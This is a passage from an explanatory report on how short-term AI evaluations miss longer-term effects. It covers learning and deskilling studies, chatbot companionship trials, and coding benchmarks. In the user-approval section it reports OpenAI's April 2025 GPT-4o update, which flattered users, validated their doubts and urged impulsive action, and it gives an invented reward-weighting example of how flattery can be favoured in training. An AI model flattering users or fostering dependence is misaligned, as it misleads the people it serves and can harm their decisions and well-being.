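With only pre-deployment records, these bounds can never show that a model helps, because the average without AI (0.7 in the invented example) always lies between them. The lower bound assumes that correct alerts achieve nothing and false alerts do as much harm as possible, while the upper bound assumes that correct alerts work perfectly and false alerts do no harm. The bounds can still be useful for working out the most harm the model could do, which is 0.035 in that example.

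The method also assumes that predictions don't change the correct answer. That is reasonable for a diagnosis, since an alert can't change whether a patient already has pneumonia, but not for predicting a complication that doctors then prevent. Counterfactual correctness can also fail, as it did at the imaginary cancer centre, where correct predictions of early death led doctors to withdraw a treatment that worked. Researchers with data from a trial of two models can look for such failures by checking whether patients did better with the model that was wrong about them. Pre-deployment records don't allow this check, because they contain no second model to compare.

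## Better results with the AI, weaker skills without it

An AI system can change the people who use it as well as the outcomes evaluators record. With an AI's help, a pupil may solve more problems and a doctor may find more tumours, yet both may get worse at doing the same work alone. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), who introduced the term temporal collapse in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, explain this using two older lines of research, on how people acquire knowledge and on how they lose skills they already have.

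### Practice and disuse

In 2006 the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage and then either reread it or write down whatever they could remember. The students who reread the passage recalled more of it five minutes later (81% against 75%), but less of it a week later (42% against 56%). The effort of recall seems to make the memory last, and an AI that supplies the answer removes the need for that effort. The timing of the test also matters, because a researcher who stopped after five minutes would have concluded that rereading works better.

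People who already have a skill may instead lose it through disuse. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge discussed industrial plants where operators watched automatic controls and took over if something went wrong. The operators became worse at manual control because they seldom used it, but they had to take over when the plant was behaving abnormally, which demanded more skill than running it on an ordinary day. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant had learned the work by hand, while their successors would never have that chance.

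A learner can lose out without getting worse. The pupil in the invented tutor example improved over the month, but by less than comparable pupils did. Studies of learners therefore need a comparison group that learns without the AI, and studies of professionals also need a measure of their skill before the AI arrived.

### A plain chatbot and a guarded tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known school trial, which compared two AI tutors among nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey in autumn 2023. One was a plain chat interface to GPT-4. The other used the same model with safeguards. According to Knowledge at Wharton, it included input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The Hechinger Report explains that teachers first went over a topic with the whole class. Each class was randomly assigned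 to practise with the plain chatbot, the guarded tutor or no technology, and then took a test. The researchers did this for four topics, with 90 minutes of practice on each.

During practice, grades were 48% higher with the plain chatbot and 127% higher with the guarded tutor than without AI. On the test, which pupils took without AI, those who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI, while those who had used the guarded tutor did about as well. If pupils without AI scored 30 out of 100 both in practice and on the test, the chatbot group would score about 44 in practice and 25 on the test, and the guarded tutor group about 68 and 30.

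Practice grades were a bad proxy for learning with either tutor. They rose with the plain chatbot while learning fell, and they more than doubled with the guarded tutor while learning stayed the same. A school that relied on them would have picked the less harmful tutor but wrongly believed that this tutor taught pupils far more than a textbook did.

Bastani and colleagues found that pupils tried to use the plain chatbot as a crutch. It is less clear why the guarded tutor didn't help. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) that pupils may have lost interest when they realised the tutor wouldn't give them the answers, although, judging by their practice grades, they were getting plenty of help from it.

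### Tests taken minutes later

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 adults, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the fraction experiments, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had been given the solution to each problem, so they could get the right answer just by asking. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

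In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of these problems, and people who had worked alone solved 74%. But the comparison was biased. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the twelve earlier problems, and people with AI could pass that threshold without understanding fractions. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 with AI. The second experiment used an unassisted pretest to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%, and the difference in how often people skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

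The assistant had the correct solutions, so the remaining gap can't be due to the AI's mistakes, and a more accurate model wouldn't necessarily close it. But the gap may not show a loss of skill either. Participants got the same pay however many problems they solved, and people who had just lost an easy source of answers may have tried less hard. Nobody tested them again the next day to see whether the effect lasted.

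According to Anthropic's summary of *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 mostly junior software engineers 35 minutes to build two features with a programming library they hadn't used before. Some had an AI assistant that could write the code. On a quiz a few minutes later, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group had finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance, so they may have given up some learning for no gain in speed.

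The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. Engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which was probably good practice. Shen and Tamkin tested only what people remembered shortly after the task, and Anthropic's summary leaves open whether such a quiz predicts long-term skill.

A third experiment found almost the opposite. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. Without AI, people with more education outperformed people with less by 0.548 standard deviations. With an assistant based on GPT-4.1, both groups did better, but the less educated group gained more (1.242 standard deviations, compared with 0.834), so the gap narrowed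 to 0.139.

Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI. Among those who had used the assistant, the less educated group was now 0.200 standard deviations behind. The two figures come from different questions, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the AI had clearly not made the groups equally capable. It also hadn't weakened anyone's performance on the follow-up, and less educated people who had used it scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. The follow-up tested whether people understood and remembered this one case, which is much narrower than general problem-solving skill.

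### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

All three experiments suggest that how people use AI affects what they learn. In the second fraction experiment, people who mostly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. Shen and Tamkin found that engineers who delegated their coding or debugging to the AI averaged under 40% on the quiz, while those who also used it to understand the code averaged 65% or more. In the Argentine experiment, people who used AI heavily wrote good emails even with little effort, but only those who combined heavy use with sustained effort did substantially better afterwards.

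*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns that participants in such studies choose how to use the AI. Stronger or more motivated participants may be more likely to ask for explanations. In the fraction experiment, people who had access to the AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Since neither group had used AI, the difference probably reflects who chose not to use it. An easy three-question pretest had shown no significant difference between the groups.

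Experiments that randomly steer people towards one kind of use avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six. In four, steering learners away from letting the AI do the work raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In another, a tutor that guided students through problems taught them no more than ordinary ChatGPT did. In the sixth, written guidance made students less likely to paste questions into the AI but didn't raise their exam scores. So the way people use AI seems to matter, but advice and design don't reliably change what they learn.

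### When a gain lasts a week

Contractor and Reyes also ran their own experiment, with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Some could use any AI tools, while the rest could use none. Everyone then took a short test without AI. About a week later they took an unannounced test and wrote a second essay, again without AI.

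Students in the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 standard deviations) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21 standard deviations). The later difference had a p-value of 0.068, meaning that if AI had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time. The later result is still the cleaner one, because nobody appears to have broken the rules in the second session. Some students did during the first test, more of them in the AI group, and excluding those who admitted it cut the immediate effect to 0.15 standard deviations.

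The experiment gave students good reasons to learn. They earned lottery tickets for correct answers on the tests, and they couldn't leave early, so they had little to gain from letting AI finish the essay quickly. Students with AI worked for as long as the others but spent more of that time reading and searching and less writing. Shen and Tamkin, by contrast, had encouraged their engineers to work as fast as possible.

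Homework is different because pupils can spend the time they save on anything they like. Contractor and Reyes describe a study by Strömberg and colleagues of Chinese secondary-school pupils, in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI did just as well in exams as their classmates if they spent as long on their homework. Contractor and Reyes caution that their own findings don't imply that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

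In the paper's own experiment, students who had AI write for them produced much better essays in the first session, by 1.5 standard deviations, but the whole advantage was gone a week later. This fits the idea that people learn little from work they delegate, but the group was only about seven students, or 9% of the AI users.

Oreopoulos and colleagues tested the effects of a guarded tutor after about a week. More than 6,000 pupils in Tennessee practised maths on NUMI, a platform with videos, exercises and worked solutions. The software randomly gave some pupils an AI tutor as well. It also required some pupils to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, so that getting an answer from the AI wouldn't be enough.

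The tutor slowed pupils down by about one question in the first exercise, but they answered more accurately and recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. A week later, among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the first type of exercise they had practised. The result was only marginally significant, and it was the most encouraging of several comparisons, so it is more likely to be a fluke. If the effect is real, the tutor modestly improved pupils' scores, but an evaluator who counted completed exercises would have recorded a loss.

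| Study | With the AI | On the later test | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Practice grades 48% higher | Grades 17% lower | After practice |
| Bastani and colleagues, guarded tutor | Practice grades 127% higher | About the same | After practice |
| Liu, Christian and colleagues, second experiment | More problems solved | 71%, against 77% without AI | Minutes |
| Shen and Tamkin | No clear gain in speed | 50%, against 67% without AI | Minutes |
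| Cruces and colleagues, less educated group | Score 1.24 SD higher | Score 0.17 SD higher | None |
| Contractor and Reyes | Essay quality 0.34 SD higher | Test score 0.21 SD higher | One week |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues, with the three-in-a-row rule | Fewer questions, more accurate answers | About 3 points higher | One week |

Both studies with a week's delay found gains, but the delay is unlikely to be the reason, since Contractor and Reyes had already found a gain in the first session. Contractor and Reyes also pooled the results of 14 other experiments and found that AI raised test scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations (SD), with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. That average includes specially designed tutors as well as ordinary chatbots, so a school can't use it to predict what will happen if pupils simply use ChatGPT.

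### Tutoring trials in schools and universities

An AI tutor appears to have lowered students' grades in ordinary university courses, although grades are weaker evidence of unassisted skill than the tests in the experiments above. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. They randomly chose which instructors would have the tutor on their course websites. It was based on GPT-4o and drew on materials the instructor selected. Between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29 standard deviations and only marginally significant.

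Unlike the pupils in Turkey, these students didn't do better even when they had the tutor. The effects on their homework scores were null or negative. Recorded participation in online activities, such as discussions, quizzes and assignments, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. About 74% of students' requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% asked for feedback on their own work.

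The trial's outcome was the end-of-semester course grade, which isn't a test of unassisted skill. If instructors gave credit for participation, students who took part less would get lower grades even if they had learned just as much. Students in the comparison sections could presumably also use ChatGPT, so the trial measured the effect of adding this tutor to the course, not the effect of AI in general.

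Grades can also overstate students' skills. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) describes a study of about 36,000 students in Israel. AI raised average grades by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 in courses that relied mostly on take-home work. The researchers concluded that AI was replacing students' effort and that their skills had not improved to match.

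It isn't clear why the Maryland tutor did badly when others did well. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts it with another trial by the same researcher, in which a little AI-supported maths practice seemed to help struggling middle-school pupils. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports better results from tools that instructors had designed. Some of these tools withheld final answers, and one explained programming errors without writing the code students would hand in. But Maryland's instructors could also choose between direct instruction and a tutoring mode, so giving instructors control is not enough on its own.

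Two further trials compared AI with human tutors. *StudentBench* (2026) reports that one-hour sessions with AI and with human tutors produced equivalent gains among 2,383 people practising for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. In a British classroom trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), pupils corrected their mistakes and misconceptions as well with AI tutoring as with human tutors alone. The trial's researchers called for studies that follow pupils for several months to see whether such immediate successes turn into lasting learning.

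### Colonoscopists after AI became routine

Doctors use colonoscopy to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Several AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination.

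Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after AI came into routine use there. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the final figures. The 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the examinations.

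This was a before-and-after comparison, so the season, an existing trend or a change in the mix of patients might explain some of the fall. For example, if doctors tended to use the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find, and the unassisted detection rate could have dropped even if the doctors' skill stayed the same.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for the same effect in Norway and didn't find it. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it and after they stopped. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

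| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the inexperienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse after having the AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval ruled out a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a drop from 28% to about 23%.

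The Norwegian study is not a fully direct test of the Polish finding, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegian doctors kept their skills because they never relied on the AI, since it didn't raise their detection rate. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first. If that practice would normally have improved their detection, their flat adjusted result could hide a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

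Other evidence is also more reassuring than the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection rates without AI did not fall after a hospital introduced it, but that study lasted three years, long enough for ordinary learning to offset a decline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-supported training improved trainees' later independent work, but it included only six doctors. The Polish result is not yet good evidence that AI causes colonoscopists to lose their skill, though it is a good reason to monitor how well they detect lesions without AI.

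### When a lost skill does no harm

Losing a skill doesn't matter if nobody needs it. Most people who own calculators can no longer work out square roots by hand, and they are no worse off. If an AI is always available and reliable, what counts is how well people perform with it, and an unassisted test measures their performance in a situation that won't arise. The developers who refused to work without AI in METR's second trial might reasonably say that such a test has little to do with their jobs.

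This argument works for some target benefits. An employer whose staff will always have an AI assistant should care more about the education gap of 0.139 that Cruces and colleagues measured with AI than about the gap that returned without it. A school that wants pupils to understand fractions can't make the same argument, because that understanding is the benefit it is trying to provide. Some skills also support others. Liu, Christian and colleagues chose fractions partly because pupils who struggle with them tend to have trouble with later mathematics.

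How available the AI has to be depends on what it adds and what it takes away. Suppose an AI raises a hospital's detection rate by 8 percentage points when it is on, but relying on it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off. If p is the share of examinations with AI, then

average change = 8p − 6(1 − p) = 14p − 6

The hospital finds more adenomas than it did before it bought the system only if it uses the AI in more than 43% of examinations. If it uses the AI for every patient, the lost skill has no effect on detection. If it uses the AI for only a third of patients, it finds fewer adenomas than before, even though a trial of assisted examinations would show a clear benefit.

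Reliability matters most when people are supposed to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI makes errors in 10% of cases and a skilled person catches 80% of them, so 2% of cases end in an uncaught error. If the person's skill declines until they catch only 40%, that figure rises to 6%, and the AI's own error rate would have to fall to about 3.3% to bring it back to 2%. This makes the debugging result in Shen and Tamkin's experiment troubling, because the engineers who used AI trailed the others most on the skill they would need to check its code.

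The argument is therefore strongest where the AI is always available, its errors are rare or do little harm, and those errors can be caught without the fading skill. A calculator meets these conditions for arithmetic, but an AI that leaves a person responsible for the difficult cases does not. That problem gets worse over time, for the reason Bainbridge gives about successors. A hospital can rely for years on doctors who learned to find growths without AI, and discover the problem only when it has to replace them.

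## User approval as a measure of user welfare

A mathematics test can show that a pupil learned less with an AI tutor, but there is no equally simple test of whether months of conversation with a chatbot have been good for someone. Companies therefore rely heavily on whether users like the chatbot. Approval is some evidence of welfare, since people usually dislike useless or unpleasant answers, but it is a proxy and can stay high while a user becomes lonelier or more dependent.

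### How approval guides development

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses user approval in training and testing. ChatGPT users can rate replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI can use these ratings in training, as one of several reward signals, to make highly rated replies more likely. Before a release, the company also runs an A/B test in which a small number of users try the new version. It then compares versions on ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use.

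A company can therefore use approval both to train a model and to help decide whether to release it. If a model has learned to please people in ways that don't help them, a test of whether it pleases people won't reveal the problem.

People approve of bad replies partly because they rate them before seeing the consequences. Suppose a user drafts an angry resignation letter and asks a chatbot for its opinion. One possible reply calls the letter brave, and another suggests waiting until Monday. The first is nicer to read, so she gives it a thumbs-up. If she sends the letter and regrets it a month later, the thumbs-up stays in the company's data. Asking her again after a month would help, but she still wouldn't know what would have happened with the other reply.

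Engagement is no easier to interpret. Someone who opens the app ten times a day may find it very useful, or may no longer feel able to make a decision without it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

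According to the second account, published on 2 May, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose training favours whichever reply has the higher weighted average of two scores. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on approval, then

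frank reply = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering reply = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The frank reply scores higher as long as w, the weight on approval, is below one third. If two separate changes each add 0.2 to w, developers who test them one at a time will see no problem. With both in place, w is 0.4, and the flattering reply scores 0.72 to the frank reply's 0.68.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the real weights. The ratings plausibly contributed, especially since OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable replies, but the accounts don't establish how much.

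Before the release, the offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared datasets, generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for either. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the evaluation and A/B test results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

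The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model gets before every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. It later promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give expert testers more influence, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

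People who tried the model probably did like it, as the A/B test indicated. The mistake was to infer that it was good for them. OpenAI noticed the flattery within days because it was visible in the replies themselves. Dependence is harder to spot because it develops in a person over weeks, and a chatbot could cause it with replies that are honest and individually helpful. A sycophancy test wouldn't detect this kind of dependence, and a measure of long-term satisfaction might not either, since people can be satisfied with something they depend on.

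Neither account measures what happened to users. The episode is good evidence that approval can hide behaviour the company considers unacceptable, but it does not show how much harm that behaviour did.

### Approval over four weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured how approval changes as people keep using a chatbot. They altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to create five versions, ranging from one that acted cold and formal to one that acted warm and eager for a relationship. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had their own experiences. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version each for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

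After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. A company that tested only one session would have overestimated warmth's lasting advantage almost threefold.

The company's choice of question would also have mattered. Participants found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones, with a difference of 0.2 points over the month, so a company that asked about helpfulness would have seen no reason to make the model warmer.

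Attachment didn't fade along with liking. People who used warm versions felt sadder when their conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this gap widened over the month even as they felt less understood. Their mood was slightly better right after talking, but that benefit shrank too. After four weeks, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10).

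Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependence because their sadness at parting from the AI rose while their liking for it fell. That share is hard to interpret alone, because ordinary fluctuations in people's answers would put some of them in this category, and the sadness rose mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. Comparing versions of the AI is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

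### Assigned conditions and chosen hours

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports another four-week trial, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or anything they liked). People could talk for as long as they wanted, and their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day.

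After adjustment for time spent with the chatbot, people assigned either voice ended the month less emotionally dependent on it and slightly less lonely than people assigned text. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything. The regression coefficients for these differences in loneliness were 0.03 to 0.04.

People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. This is only a correlation. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to the chatbot more. The advantages of voice disappeared among heavy users, but this finding has the same weakness, because people chose how much to use the chatbot.

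Adjusting for time also makes the estimated effects of the assigned conditions less reliable. People assigned the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people assigned text averaged 4.4, so the assignment affected how long they talked. Six minutes a day was ordinary with the expressive voice, but a text user who spent that long was keener than most. Comparing people who talked for equally long may therefore mean comparing different kinds of people, which random assignment is supposed to prevent. If longer conversations do make people lonelier, the adjustment also hides any harm the voice caused by keeping them talking.

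Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial, and so did socialising. Because every participant used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether chatbot use or something else, such as the holidays, had caused either change.

### Comparisons with life without the chatbot

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to talk to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or, as a control, to play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships, though a study this small could easily miss a modest one. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, but these were not necessarily harmful, because the measure counted both helpful and harmful effects.

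UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-year students. Some chatted daily with "Sam", an AI that researchers had designed to be an ideal supportive friend. Others texted a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after journaling. But after two weeks, only those who had texted another student were less lonely, even though Sam had expressed more empathy than the human partners.

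The comparison with human texting was not entirely even. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that the paired students had briefly met in person beforehand, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. Sam also did no better than journaling at reducing loneliness, and neither point affects that comparison.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and enforced this with software that blocked more than thirty assistants. The people who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for one day, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person and spent no less time working. Their emotional state and broader well-being did not change significantly.

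Few of these people had been using ChatGPT for companionship. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. Ratings of individual replies could not reveal this effect, because each answer might deserve a thumbs-up even as the user gradually had fewer of the small conversations that the answers replaced.

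Two weeks after the break, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This later result is less secure because about 76% of the two-week group answered the follow-up survey but only 66% of the one-day group did, so the remaining groups may have been less alike. People also knew how long they had given up AI for, and those in the two-week group may have wanted to believe it had helped them.

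The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that long hours of use explain the loneliness of heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial. People who had used AI for hours a day benefited no more from giving it up than lighter users did. People with older ChatGPT accounts did benefit more, perhaps because AI had become a bigger part of their routines.

### Chatbots for mental health

Chatbots designed for therapy have done better in short trials that measured symptoms instead of approval. In 2017, Kathleen Fitzpatrick, Alison Darcy and Molly Vierhile gave 70 students either Woebot, a chatbot based on cognitive behavioural therapy, or an e-book about depression. After two weeks, depression had fallen more in the Woebot group.

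In 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues published a trial of Therabot, which uses generative AI. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores improved by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list, a difference of 3.5. At eight weeks the improvements were 7.9 and 4.2, a difference of 3.7, so the benefit lasted at least another month.

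People on a waiting list get no treatment, so almost any treatment looks good by comparison. Some of the difference may have come from participants expecting to improve, or from their having something to do about the problem each day. An e-book is a slightly stronger comparison, but neither trial shows how a chatbot compares with a therapist.

Results from longer follow-up are less encouraging. In 2024, Zhong, Luo and Zhang combined 18 randomised trials of mental-health chatbots and found modest improvements in depression and anxiety, clearest at about eight weeks, but no substantial effect on either at three-month follow-up. The trials mostly tested systems older than Therabot, so newer ones might have more lasting effects. But a clinic can't assume that an improvement at four or eight weeks will remain three months later.

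### Whether loneliness comes first

Surveys that find more loneliness among chatbot users can't rule out that loneliness led them to chatbots. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and people who used it as a friend were lonelier. Gallup's researchers say the survey can't determine whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explains the pattern. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

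Following the same people over time helps a little. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* describes a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When the researchers used a single question about emotional isolation, more use of chatbots for company predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a loss of connection. The evidence of harm therefore comes from the weaker measure, and the researchers called their analyses exploratory.

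A longer gap between surveys gives participants more time to drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers AI characters to talk to, and contacted them again about a year later. Only 439 returned. The paper reports that sustained companionship with AI predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. It adjusts statistically for the dropouts, but such adjustments rest on assumptions about why they left.

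Short-term relief also matters in its own right. Students in the texting trial felt less negative after talking to Sam. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than journaling or watching YouTube, and about as much as talking to a stranger. Students are surrounded by potential friends, but Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the texting study, suggests that AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults, who have less human contact to lose.

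A good rating after one conversation may be a sound measure of relief. Temporal collapse occurs when a company uses that rating to claim that people are less lonely in general.

### Testing repeated interaction

One response to these problems is to evaluate many conversations with the same person. A developer can assign people different versions of a chatbot, have them use it repeatedly, and measure loneliness, dependence and contact with others before, during and after. Kirk and colleagues also had 1,506 people talk to the AI only once, then surveyed them a month later. A single conversation had no effect on people's desire for future AI companionship, but a month of conversations with a warm version increased it.

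Developers can also examine long conversations without recruiting participants. Fang and colleagues used AI classifiers to label messages for signs such as seeking support, or distress when the chatbot was unavailable. This is much cheaper than a trial and can cover far more people, but a transcript doesn't show whether the user has stopped calling a friend. Some developers generate long conversations with simulated users, but these have no real friendships that chatbot use could affect.

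Trials of repeated use also have limits. The longest randomised studies of companionship and emotional use discussed here lasted four weeks, and most participants talked for only a few minutes a day, as researchers had asked them to. People who choose to spend hours a day with a chatbot may respond differently. The product may also change during a longer study. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after launching it, so a twelve-month study of its users would have covered several different models.

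Average results can also miss rare but serious harm. Suppose a chatbot contributes to a mental-health crisis in one user in 1,000. In a trial with 2,000 participants, half of them using the chatbot, the expected number of such crises would be one, too few to distinguish from chance. Among the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025, the same rate would mean 500,000 crises. Researchers also monitor participants and may step in when someone is in distress, which makes a trial safer than ordinary use. To find harms this rare, companies would have to follow up reports from users and their families, but a report alone can't show whether the crisis would have happened without the chatbot.

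## Code that passes its tests and costs more later

Developers of AI coding systems rely heavily on automated tests, which run the code and check the results. Software seems easier to evaluate than conversation because a computer can do this checking. But a company that asks for a new feature also wants secure code that its staff can still understand and change next year, and the tests seldom cover these qualities.

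### What the tests measure

For short programming problems, the usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs written by the model passes every test. Evaluators have the model write n programs for a problem, count the number c that pass, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 3 out of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The higher figure matters only to someone who can tell which of the five programs is right. In a benchmark the tests do this, but developers starting on a new feature rarely have a complete set of tests for it.

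SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts with an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers have already resolved. The model gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix, then writes a change without seeing the tests. Some of the tests check that the change fixes the issue, and others check that everything else still works. SWE-bench Verified, a subset from 2024, contains 500 problems that software engineers screened for errors.

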